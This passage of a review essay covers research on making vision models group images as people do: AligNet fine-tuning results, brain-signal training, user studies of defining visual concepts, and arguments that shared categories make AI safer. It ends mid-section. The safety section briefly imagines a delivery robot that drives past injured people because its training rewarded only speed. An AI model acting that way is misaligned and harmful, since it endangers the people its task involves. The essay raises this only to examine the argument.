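On THINGS, the seven main students scored between 35% and 51% before fine-tuning and between 59% and 63% after. For the 118 photographs that people had arranged by similarity, the large ViT's correlation with the human arrangement rose from 0.04 to 0.75.

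The broad triplets in Levels are a better test, because they use different images and different people. The table gives the percentage odd-one-out accuracy on them for each student and for two partial versions of the method. In the "unaligned teacher" version, students learned from the SigLIP teacher without its adjustment to human answers. In the "linear only" version, the researchers fitted an adjustment like the teacher's directly to the original student, without fine-tuning.

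| Student | Before | Unaligned teacher | Linear only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 40.1 | 58.8 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| ViT, medium | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT, large | 35.5 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |

All the students finish between 66% and 69%, but the source of their gains differs. For the three ViTs, which had learned from ImageNet labels, about two thirds of the gain comes from the unaligned teacher and needs no odd-one-out answers from people. That teacher still had plenty of human input, because it had learned from captions. For CapPa and SigLIP, which had also learned from captions, the linear adjustment to human answers does about as well as the full method, so they seem to have had the right information already.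 DINOv2 became worse with the unaligned teacher and better with the aligned one, so its gain depends most clearly on human answers.

Five of the seven students started below the unaligned teacher's score of 50.2% and finished above it. Copying the teacher's answers accurately can't alone explain this. The way the triplets were chosen is a likely reason, because each one contained two images that the researchers had already put in the same cluster.

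On fine triplets, human answers added less. The large ViT rose from 40.8% to 57.5% with the unaligned teacher and to 59.5% with the aligned one. DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over triplets they find difficult, but on broad triplets the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times, with correlations of at most 0.18. After AligNet training, the correlations were about 0.5 according to the main text, but closer to 0.4 according to the supplement.

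The seven students also became much more alike. Because they all learned to reproduce the same teacher's similarities, their agreement is not independent evidence of how people organise the world.

### Later tests of the same models

The accuracies Born and colleagues measured on ImageNet-HSJ match the pattern in Levels. After they refitted the models to that dataset, without context, the AligNet versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP were only about one percentage point ahead of the originals, while the AligNet version of the ViT was still 12.5 points ahead of its original. A linear adjustment is nearly enough for some models, but a network trained on labels needs deeper changes. Several of the researchers also worked on AligNet, so the test isn't independent.

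*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares nine AligNet models with their originals. Average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The models also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with the average correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40. The brain result is smaller but more informative, because the teacher was not fitted to brain activity.

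### Performance on other tasks

In one-shot tests, with a single labelled example of each class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The best case was DINOv2 on breeds of cats and dogs, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level.

Most of this improvement doesn't need human answers. Students of the aligned and unaligned teachers differed much less from each other than from the original models. Students of the aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a statistically significant difference. But Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues attribute a large part of the one-shot improvement to the teacher model and the way they transfer its knowledge.

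The choice of questions mattered more. Triplets of random images gave consistently and substantially worse one-shot accuracy than triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets with two images from one ImageNet class and one from another worked as well as those drawn from clusters. So for one-shot learning, the human-aligned clusters have no advantage over ordinary labels for choosing the triplets.

BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks, tests whether a model can still classify images correctly when the examples within a category differ between training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every model on all four benchmarks. The teacher also improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own answers, so the gains don't come only from weak models copying a strong one.

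But BREEDS and the ten million triplets are both built from ImageNet, so the students had probably seen poodles during fine-tuning, in questions that grouped them with similar animals. A good result shows that a student can extend "dog" to breeds missing from the classifier's examples, but not that it can handle breeds it has never seen. BREEDS also seems to measure something very close to what networks learn from the triplets, because a network trained from scratch on AligNet alone did about as well as the others on two of the benchmarks, even though its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP.

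ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong. All the models improved on it, by 5.6 percentage points on average and up to 9.5. The medium ViT still classified only 15.2% of the photographs correctly.

After training, SigLIP got slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions such as sketches and sculptures. DINOv1 got worse at judging distortions of small image patches, though by less than one percentage point. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or got worse on the variants of ImageNet, but it usually still improved on one-shot tests and BREEDS. Stronger models have less to gain from this teacher, so results from 2025 models may overstate how much the method would help current ones.

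### Would people's own answers be enough?

Direct training on THINGS may have failed only because 1,854 images are too few, so the failure doesn't show that human answers are unsuitable for fine-tuning. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues reduced either the number of images or the number of triplets by a factor of 100, which would be roughly 13,000 images or 100,000 triplets, most of the one-shot improvement remained.

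People could answer 100,000 questions for about $500 in wages, at the rate paid to the THINGS workers. Each answer would be a single choice rather than a set of probabilities like the teacher's, so the answers would be noisier and the researchers might need several per question. Still, fine-tuning a model on people's answers about a varied sample of ImageNet triplets would show much more directly whether the teacher is necessary.

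*Beginning with You* (2025), which uses human judgements at the start of training instead of the end, provides some evidence that variety matters. It uses about 20,000 triplets from a dataset called NIGHTS, and the benefits are largest on tests whose objects overlap with those in the triplets. The type of judgement may matter too. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites gains in counting objects, finding particular objects and dividing images into regions for models fine-tuned with DreamSim, which also learns from people's judgements of image similarity.

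### Did the students learn a hierarchy?

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured how the distance between pairs of images changed during fine-tuning, and compared the changes with WordNet. They expressed each change relative to the others, in standard deviations, because stretching all distances equally would mean nothing. The table gives average changes for the medium ViT. Negative numbers mean images moved closer together.

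| Relation between the images | AligNet | Unaligned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same basic category | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same broad category | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Different broad categories | +0.40 | −0.10 |

The closer two images are in WordNet, the more AligNet moves their representations together. Lampinen and Greff conclude that the method organises images by human concept hierarchies without explicit supervision to do so. The procedure gives the student models no hierarchy, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does supply grouping through the clusters that determine the questions and through the teacher's answers.

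A single flat set of clusters could produce the same pattern. Suppose fine-tuning moved each pair of images in the same cluster one unit closer together and every other pair one unit further apart. Suppose also that 95% of pairs from the same narrow category share a cluster, compared with 85% from the same basic category, 40% from the same broad category and 5% of all other pairs. The average changes in distance would be −0.9, −0.7, +0.2 and +0.9. They would increase with each broader level of WordNet, even though the training used only one level of grouping.

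The teacher's probabilities contain more information than this, so the students may well have learned several levels. Counting how many random sets of four fit a tree before and after fine-tuning would be a better test, because average distances can't show whether the groups are nested.

Surprisingly, training with the unaligned teacher also brought images from the same broad category closer together, by about as much as AligNet did. The human answers made the biggest difference within narrow categories, where the unaligned version pushed images apart. This is odd, because the THINGS triplets are mostly about broad distinctions. After examining the pairs on which the two versions differed most, the researchers suggest that the unaligned version relied more on colour and style, for example by separating black-and-white photographs from colour ones.

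The researchers checked this by asking 49 people to rate 200 pairs of images for similarity of content. Each pair came from one ImageNet category, and AligNet and the unaligned version disagreed strongly about how similar the two images were. Every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for AligNet and −0.12 for the unaligned version. The instructions were to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured AligNet if the researchers' explanation is right. The result supports the claim that AligNet gives more weight to what an image shows, but not the claim that its groups form a tree.

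### Brain signals instead of answers

Researchers can also get a person's groupings from brain activity instead of asking questions. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used fMRI scans of people looking at pictures. They represented the relations between objects as two networks, one from the brain signals and one from the vision model. Training alternated between matching the two networks and changing the representations to make their relations more alike. The researchers trained on 150 categories and tested on 50 others.

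Larger models aren't necessarily better at recognizing broad categories, which motivated this work. When DINOv2 grew from 22 million to 304 million parameters, its one-shot accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on narrow categories such as "swan" but fell from 54.4% to 52.8% on broad ones such as "bird".

A model's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 43.7% to 49.9% after training on brain signals. This is well below AligNet's accuracy, but the model had not been trained on any odd-one-out answers. CLIP's silhouette score rose from 0.14 to 0.24 for eight broader groups of the unseen categories, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for three even broader groups. The models' similarities also became more like WordNet's, which the training had not used.

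The transfer to unseen categories is the strongest part of this result because it rules out simple memorisation of the 150 categories. But the main comparisons are with the same models before this training, so they don't separate the effect of the brain signals from the effect that any training that pulls related objects together might have. That more general effect accounted for a large share of AligNet's gains. Training with a second vision model in place of the brain signals would help to separate the two.

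### Different features for different categories

AligNet gives each student one new arrangement of all its images. It improved agreement with people's ratings of pairs within a category for animals and automobiles, but the full method and the partial versions did not apparently differ for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

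Another possibility is that people use different features for different categories. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, examined this by pruning, which removes some of the numbers in a representation and leaves the rest unchanged. For each category, they kept the numbers that best predicted people's similarity ratings. In earlier work by the same group, keeping only 20% of the numbers in one layer of a network raised the share of variation explained in ratings of animals from 61% to 75%.

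The new study found that different numbers were kept for different categories. Because a network often stores the same information in several places, two different selections could be equivalent, so Bavaresco and colleagues also compared the directions along which the selected numbers vary. These differed between categories too. Even within a category, the best features for predicting similarity among very similar objects differed from those for less similar objects.

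If this holds generally, no single set of distances will reproduce a person's whole concept hierarchy. The features that separate furniture from animals may be useless for separating armchairs from stools. A model could instead use different features at each fork of an elicited tree, selected using the person's answers about the images below that fork. This would require enough answers at every fork, but random triplets rarely provide enough for the lower forks.

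## Interviews and user studies with people defining a visual concept

Someone who wants a classifier for a particular concept, such as "healthy food", usually starts with the name and has to work out what it covers, unlike someone answering odd-one-out questions, who never has to name a category. Recent systems help by suggesting sub-categories, showing difficult pictures and revising a written definition as the person responds. They can produce a working classifier in under an hour, but they may also change the concept the person started with.

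### How content moderators draw a boundary

Content moderators decide which images a platform should remove, using concepts that people often dispute. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 definitions written by professional moderators and the discussions behind them. They also interviewed five moderators for an hour each. The moderators first defined a new concept while thinking aloud, then talked about what they had found difficult.

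Moderators typically split a compound concept into simpler ones and list what counts and what doesn't. For "beautiful images", a city park might count and a factory might not. Moderators then look for borderline pictures, such as one of an industrial site that has become a park, to find cases the definition doesn't settle. The interviewed moderators found this step the hardest. Similarity search returned pictures that looked alike but weren't borderline, and language models suggested searches that didn't account for how cropped, blurred and cluttered real pictures are.

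### From a name to a written definition

The Agile Deliberation system, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, supports both steps. The user enters a name and a short description. A language model divides the concept into at most three simpler ones joined by "and" or "or", then proposes sub-concepts for each, with example pictures. The user includes, excludes or discards each sub-concept. One resulting definition of "healthy food" included healthy dishes and healthy drinks but excluded processed food, raw ingredients and pictures where food isn't the main subject.

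This hierarchy is made of conditions, unlike a tree that groups things by similarity. A picture counts as healthy food if it fits at least one included sub-concept and no excluded one. Sub-concepts can overlap, so a salad with mayonnaise fits both the included "healthy dish" and the excluded "processed food", and therefore doesn't count. The definition only separates healthy food from everything else, so it can't be used to tell whether a salad is more like a smoothie or a pizza.

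To find borderline pictures, a language model writes search queries such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and the program retrieves 50 to 100 images for each. It sorts them into clusters by appearance and favours clusters where the classifier has made mistakes or the user has written comments. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then writes one sentence for each of 25 pictures, saying what makes it ambiguous. The user sees about five pictures with similar sentences at a time, so each batch is about one question, such as how much cream a healthy salad can have.

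The user labels these pictures and can explain any disagreement with the classifier in a few words. A language model drafts five revised definitions. The program keeps the three that best fit the new batch, then picks the one that best fits all the labels so far. The classifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the definition in its prompt, so updating it means rewriting the definition rather than training a network.

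### Nine people and eighteen sessions

Nine people from the researchers' organisation, none of them professional moderators, tested Agile Deliberation. Each had two 90-minute sessions, one with the system and one with a manual version. In the manual version, they searched for images and wrote the definition themselves, with an automatically generated definition for reference. After about 45 minutes of defining, they labelled 200 new images, and the researchers scored each person's classifier against that person's labels. The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play" (images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment).

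The study scored classifiers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of images the classifier accepts that the person also accepts) and recall R (the share of images the person accepts that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives average scores. The automatic definition comes from Modeling Collaborator, an earlier system in which a language model expands the description without the user's help.

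| Concept | Method used | Description only | Automatic definition | Person's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

People who used Agile Deliberation ended six and eight points above the automatic definition. This is the fairest comparison because it uses the same people and labels.

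The evidence that the system beats manual work is weaker, because each person defined a different concept in each session, so different people used the two methods for any one concept. The researchers claim an advantage of more than 3% in the abstract. That is the difference for "paid to play", where the system's definitions gained 11 points over the bare description and the manual ones gained 8. With nine people divided between the two methods, three points could easily be chance. For "healthy food" the difference is 13 points, but the manual group started at 0.82 and had less room to improve. The researchers also tried the definitions on two smaller models from the Qwen family. On those models, the manual definitions of "paid to play" gained more, 15 and 12 points against 6 and 10 for the system's.

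The survey results are more convincing. People reported less effort (3.11 against 4.67) and less stress (1.67 against 3.00) with Agile Deliberation, and both differences were statistically significant. All nine preferred it, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if people were equally likely to prefer either version. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but politeness towards colleagues might. People did not find it noticeably easier to write a comprehensive definition with Agile Deliberation (4.11 against 4.00).

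### Twenty maps of a hundred pictures

Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, asked 20 staff and students from IT-related fields to describe how 100 generated pictures of people in different occupations were alike or different, apart from the occupations. The participants received no suggestions. They spent about 45 minutes exploring the pictures, which they could move around on a large touch table, and typed concepts into a map on a laptop.

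The participants typed 698 labels. Two researchers split labels that contained several concepts, dropped vague ones and merged those with the same meaning, such as "men" and "male". This left 343 distinct concepts. None appeared in all 20 maps, and about 60% appeared in only one. The most common, "male", appeared in 15.

The 60% figure overstates how much people differed, because it counts each distinct concept once, however many people used it. On average, each map had ten concepts that no one else named, or about 200 in total, which is less than a third of the labels people typed. People can also leave out a concept without disagreeing about it. Someone who didn't write "glasses" would still agree that some of the people are wearing them. In an odd-one-out study, everyone answers the question they are shown, so two people who give different answers to it do disagree.

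Eschner and colleagues also tested whether CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, could find the pictures that each concept applied to. First, 146 crowd workers judged which pictures contained which concepts. A rank test then checked whether CLIP scored the pictures with a concept higher than those without it. The measure was

r = Z / √100,

where Z is the standardised result of the test and 100 is the number of pictures. An r of 0.3 counted as a moderate link. For the median participant, only 20.3% of concepts reached it. Among the 24 concepts that at least five people named, 15 did, including "female" but not "male".

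A concept found in three pictures or fewer cannot meet this threshold, even if CLIP ranks those pictures at the top. With n such pictures, r is only about 0.017 × √(n(100 − n)), which is 0.17 for one picture and 0.29 for three. Many of the less popular concepts were objects in a single picture, such as a walkie-talkie. The threshold is lenient for common concepts. If half the pictures contain a concept, an r of 0.3 means that a picture with it outranks one without it only 67% of the time. CLIP's failures on common concepts are therefore real, but the 20.3% figure understates what it can do. The researchers also used a small, older version of CLIP, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

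Few participants built anything like a single tree. In 14 of the 20 maps, the main pattern was a set of small separate groups, each with a topic such as "background" or "facial expression" in the middle and its possible values around it. These topics, which librarians call facets, don't nest, since hair colour isn't a kind of background or vice versa. To turn six facets (the median number per person) into a tree, someone would have to choose among 720 possible orders for the splits. The instructions probably encouraged facets by ruling out occupation, the most obvious way to sort these pictures.

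The groups people made on the table also differed from the concepts they named. Thirteen participants arranged pictures in a way that clearly separated at least one of the 343 concepts, but six of them had none of those concepts in their own maps. Six people grouped pictures that looked like they were from the 1900s to the 1940s, while only one person named that period. Some of them may have been sorting by black and white, which would also group old-looking photographs. Even so, a researcher with only the maps would have missed some of the groups people made on the table.

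### Does the process create the category?

A person answering triplet questions normally gets no feedback and never sees the tree that the researcher builds from the answers. Agile Deliberation instead shows users suggested sub-concepts, the classifier's decisions and a rewritten definition, and they may adopt any of them.

People's concepts also change without suggestions. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81.7% of the time. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine. When people could sort items into named groups while labelling, they revised more labels and were more consistent in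 the end. The groups may have clarified what people thought, or the names may only have reminded them of earlier decisions.

Studies of people grading text show the same ambiguity. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They gave some bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own criteria by applying them to real writing, which suggests that applying criteria can bring out standards people already had. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are instead reacting to the particular outputs they see.

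People may be especially likely to accept suggestions from a system. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people rarely deleted criteria that the system had derived, and after checking these criteria, they treated them as a fixed basis for later changes. Agile Deliberation instructs its language model to favour well-known categories that most people would accept. A user might agree to such a category without having thought of it themselves, so several users might seem to share a concept because they accepted the same suggestion. Eschner and colleagues warn that automatic suggestions could make people's concepts less diverse.

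The scores for "healthy food" hint at how much the concept can vary. A classifier given only the description should accept about the same images whoever the user is, so the number of images a person accepts should be proportional to precision divided by recall. This ratio is 0.33 / 0.99 = 0.33 for the Agile group and 0.73 / 0.92 = 0.79 for the manual group, so the manual group accepted about 2.4 times as many images as the Agile group.

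Wang, Stretcu and colleagues suggest that the manual group had an easier concept in mind. But everyone labelled the images after their session, so spending 45 minutes on borderline salad images could also have made the Agile group stricter. The difference is reversed for "paid to play", where the Agile group accepted about 1.3 times as many images as the manual group, so there is no consistent effect. Labelling the images both before and after the session would have helped separate the two explanations.

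The researchers assumed that defining a concept once would fix its boundary for that person and bias a second attempt, so they gave each person two different concepts. This was a sensible way to compare two tools, but it meant that nobody defined the same concept twice, and nobody came back weeks later. The study can therefore show how the sessions felt and how well a classifier matched a person that day, but not whether the definition would hold after a month or for a different set of borderline pictures.

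It doesn't matter much to a moderation team if a rule didn't exist before the session, because the team needs a rule it can apply and defend. But a category that the system helped to create is a poor standard for a researcher who wants to check whether a model groups images as people do, particularly if a similar model suggested the category.

### Answering triplets or giving reasons

No study here had the same people both answer triplets and write definitions, so effort can only be compared indirectly. At three seconds per question, the 1,800 answers behind Yin and colleagues' clothing tree would take 90 minutes, as long as one Agile Deliberation session. Those answers produced a tree of 900 images, while the session produced one boundary that a classifier can apply to any image.

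The closest direct comparison used text. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people built filters for unwanted YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model, with 15 minutes for each method. Labelling, the task most like answering triplets, was the least mentally demanding and the least frustrating, but people looked at 133 comments on average while labelling, compared with 53 while writing instructions. Instructions also produced better filters, with an F1 score 0.14 higher than labelling.

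People found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about what they disliked but couldn't define it, and writing instructions easiest when their preferences were general and clear. One participant found writing instructions more tiring because each small correction meant trying the filter again. Another resented making dozens of small decisions to express a preference they could simply have stated. Participants did not clearly prefer either method overall.

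Words have a bigger advantage in large collections. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Words are all you need?* that rating every pair among 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion judgements, whereas the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of images. They used language models to compare people's descriptions, and the results matched human similarity ratings better than image models did. Combining descriptions with image models worked best. Well-chosen triplets would also need far fewer judgements than rating every pair, so descriptions save less work than these numbers suggest.

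After people name concepts, someone also has to decide which images each concept applies to. Eschner and colleagues' study had 343 concepts and 100 pictures, which required 34,300 decisions, each made by at least three crowd workers. A good vision-language model could now do much of that work, but people would still have to check the concepts that only one person uses, since nobody else can say exactly what that person meant.

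## The argument that shared categories make AI systems safer

Some researchers hope that teaching machines to group things as people do will make them safer as well as more accurate. The argument has four steps:

1. People instruct and supervise AI systems using their own categories.
2. A system that divides up the world differently can follow an instruction as it interprets it and still do the wrong thing.
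3. Comparing the system's groupings with people's can reveal the difference.
4. Correcting the difference makes the system behave better in new situations.

Different researchers have supplied different parts of this argument, and the evidence for some parts is much better than for others.

### Instructions that depend on a category

In *Concept Safety*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2015) began with the difficulty of giving an AI even a simple rule such as "Stay within this lead box". It is hard to define the box rigorously for a machine whose concepts may be unlike ours. *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* gives harder examples, such as well-being and rights, which an AI may need to act on although no one can define them exactly.

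Sotala suggested that machines might learn human-like concepts without much help, because if there is one best way to organise the data for a given task, a brain and a computer might both arrive at it. In the comments, Sotala conceded that this requires two further assumptions. The first is that the same organisation is best for biological cells and digital computers, which Sotala thought was probably untrue if taken literally. The second is that evolution has brought the brain close to that organisation, which is doubtful for recent skills such as abstract mathematics. Later results with vision models don't favour the idea either. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, networks trained with different objectives organised images quite differently from one another, so they can't all have reached the same best arrangement.

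People tend to assume that a machine classifies as they do, which Mueller calls "cognitive anthropomorphism", and this adds to the risk. People can often tell that a blurred figure is a person even if they can't make out its age or sex, whereas blurring can severely impair a classifier. Someone who doesn't know this may rely on the classifier in conditions where it fails.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can attempt value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values. They give the example of young children, who think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child could both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about who has more. Their AI examples include a classifier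 that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

These cases show that a mismatch in categories can do harm, but they don't show that shared concepts have to come first. People's concepts differ too. As the paper notes, one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and they can still talk about apples. The paper therefore aims only for AI systems to share concepts with people about as well as people share them with each other.

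### Mistaking ignorance for preference

The most precise version of the claim comes from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes Alice knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

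They turned this situation into a set of mazes and compared two programs. One inferred only which goal the walker preferred, while the other also accounted for whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts. When the walker knew about the shortcuts, the programs did about equally well. In the hardest case, the walker didn't know about them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The simpler program inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the other inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same walks, 70% named the right goal in this case, compared with at least 98% in the other three cases.

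The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward a program could lose by ignoring the person's concepts:

gap ≤ γRD / (1 − γ)².

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. D measures how far the person's beliefs about what an action will do can differ from the truth, from 0 to 2. The limit rises steeply for long plans, but it is too loose to be of much use in Alice's case. Her belief about the door is completely wrong, so D is 2, and with γ at 0.9 the limit is 180R. But the total reward always lies between −10R and 10R, so no two plans can differ by more than 20R. The mazes are therefore better evidence than the formula, although they are very simple and the researchers told the program in advance which feature a walker might miss.

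The mazes also support a slightly different idea from shared categories, that an AI system needs a good model of people's concepts but can have other concepts of its own. The successful program represented both the shortcuts and the possibility that the walker didn't know about them. A program that shared Alice's view of the city could not alert her to the unlocked building.

### Whether comparisons reveal the difference

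Odd-one-out questions can reveal some mismatches between human and classifier categories. Most people would presumably pair a wolf in snow with a wolf on grass rather than with a fox in snow, while a classifier that relies on snow might pair the two snowy pictures. In this case, an ordinary accuracy test on wolves without snow would expose the same fault, but human groupings are more useful where labels give no answer. Both kinds of test depend on someone choosing the right pictures. The gap in the Uber car's system would have shown up only if someone had included people crossing away from a crosswalk.

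Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. If every wolf in the test is standing in snow and nothing else is, a network that groups by snow will give the same answers as a person who groups by species. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem for a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the speaker does fits both. Rane, Bruna and colleagues use this example to argue that fluent language doesn't prove shared concepts, but the same problem applies equally to answers about similarity. They also accept that a model's representations can correspond to people's without the model using the concepts as people do.

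*Similarity Field Theory* (2025) makes the same point about safety. AI systems learn from labels, judgements and policies that record what people recognise as safe, but these records may not fully determine what is safe. A system could therefore get better at meeting people's criteria without becoming safer. This is a logical possibility rather than an experimental finding, but it applies to any method that trains a system on human answers.

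One response is to compare the AI's internal activity with human brain activity. Sotala proposed training a program to read concepts from brain activity, then training the AI so that the same program could find those concepts in the AI's internal activity. A related method from Chen and colleagues, ten years later, trains with brain scans, but it too matches only how objects relate to one another. A more practical response is that inner workings matter here mainly because they determine what a system does in untested cases. Researchers can therefore test it on pictures that separate the likely explanations for its behavior, such as wolves in zoos and wolves in drawings. These tests rule out particular shortcuts, but there may always be one that nobody thought of.

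### From animals and clothes to harm

A network could group dogs and sofas exactly as people do and still have no useful concept of harm or consent. A photograph of one person carrying another might show a rescue or a kidnapping, and even a perfect grouping of images by visible content might put the two together.

Researchers can instead ask people about harmful and harmless actions, as Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People judged how similar the actions were and, separately, how moral each one was. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI agent whose similarity judgments were more human-like would take fewer bad actions while learning the moral scores. For example, if someone scolds a robot for stealing sweets,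 it should avoid worse thefts without having to try them first.

The agent predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In a simple case, it knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions, and the new action is equally similar to both. The prediction is

predicted score = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t),

where s is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and t is the similarity of the two known actions to each other. Suppose stealing sweets scores −1, stealing a bicycle scores −2, and t is 0.5. If the agent gives stealing a purse a similarity of 0.6 to both, it predicts −1.2. If it gives a similarity of only 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and has little reason to hold back.

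Wynn and colleagues took similarities from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT. Each agent practised on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher moral scores and took fewer immoral actions in both phases. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten kinds of human judgement, including fairness and honesty, and found much the same pattern. The exception was judgements of an action's difficulty. Human-like similarities didn't significantly help with new actions there, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

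A control experiment rewarded the agents for the number of characters in a description. Human-like similarities were not the best choice for that task, which suggests that they help with learning human values in particular rather than with learning in general. In simulations, partial agreement below a certain level made an agent do worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

This answers the objection for written descriptions of actions, but not for pictures of animals or clothes. All 50 actions came from the "Justice" part of one collection of moral scenarios, and all the scores came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. A concept hierarchy of everyday objects probably wouldn't have helped the agents much.

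### Knowing a category and acting on it

A system can represent a category well without using it to decide what to do. A delivery robot might group injured people together just as a nurse would, yet drive past them because its training rewarded only speed. Fine-tuning on people's similarity answers changes which images the network treats as alike, but it doesn't train the robot to stop for someone who is injured.

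The agents in Wynn's experiments couldn't fail in this way, because their only aim was to earn the scores that people had assigned. The results therefore show that human-like similarities help a system that is already trying to satisfy people, but the experiments didn't test systems with other aims. Wynn and colleagues call such similarities helpful but not sufficient. This objection limits the argument for shared categories to mistakes that come from misunderstanding.

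### More human-like is not always better

If correcting a system's categories improves its behaviour in new situations, more human-like models should learn new tasks more easily. Some evidence supports this. One of Muttenthaler and Greff's models originally placed pictures of lizards close to those of some plants and fruit, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it placed them closer to other animals, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of "animal". AligNet also made models more robust on several tests.

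Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, expected a more complicated pattern. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering anchored questions, such as whether it is more like a dog or a truck. If the student's own view of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of these questions, each answer carries at most this many bits of information:

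1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

With no disagreement, each answer gives the student one bit of information. At 10% disagreement it gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 40% it gives only 0.03 bits, and the student needs about 34 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. At 90%, however, each answer again gives 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that they and the teacher nearly always disagree can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning, with the worst learning at medium agreement.

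They tested this on 491 vision models, using the human ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. On average, the most human-like models were the best at learning new classes from a few examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The pattern was the same for black-and-white sketches of familiar objects: the five most human-like models by one measure recognised 48% of them, the five closest to average 27%, and the five least human-like 38%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that being human-like is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They add that if researchers can't align a model closely with people, for instance because they have too little human data, it may be better not to try.

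It is less clear that the U-shape confirms the theory. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, which is chance, but the test measured how far each model was from the average of all 491 models. The theory's student also reverses people's answers at the low end, which real models may not do. Another explanation is that families of models differ in many ways at once. For example, the BEiT models all had very low agreement with people and all learned well from few examples. The measure of agreement accounted for about a fifth of the variation in learning from one example per class.

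Making a model more human-like isn't always enough either. When Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues fitted CLIP to human answers alone, it became more human-like but worse at learning new classes. The method used to make a model more human-like seems to matter as much as the degree of human-likeness it reaches.

### Copying people's mistakes

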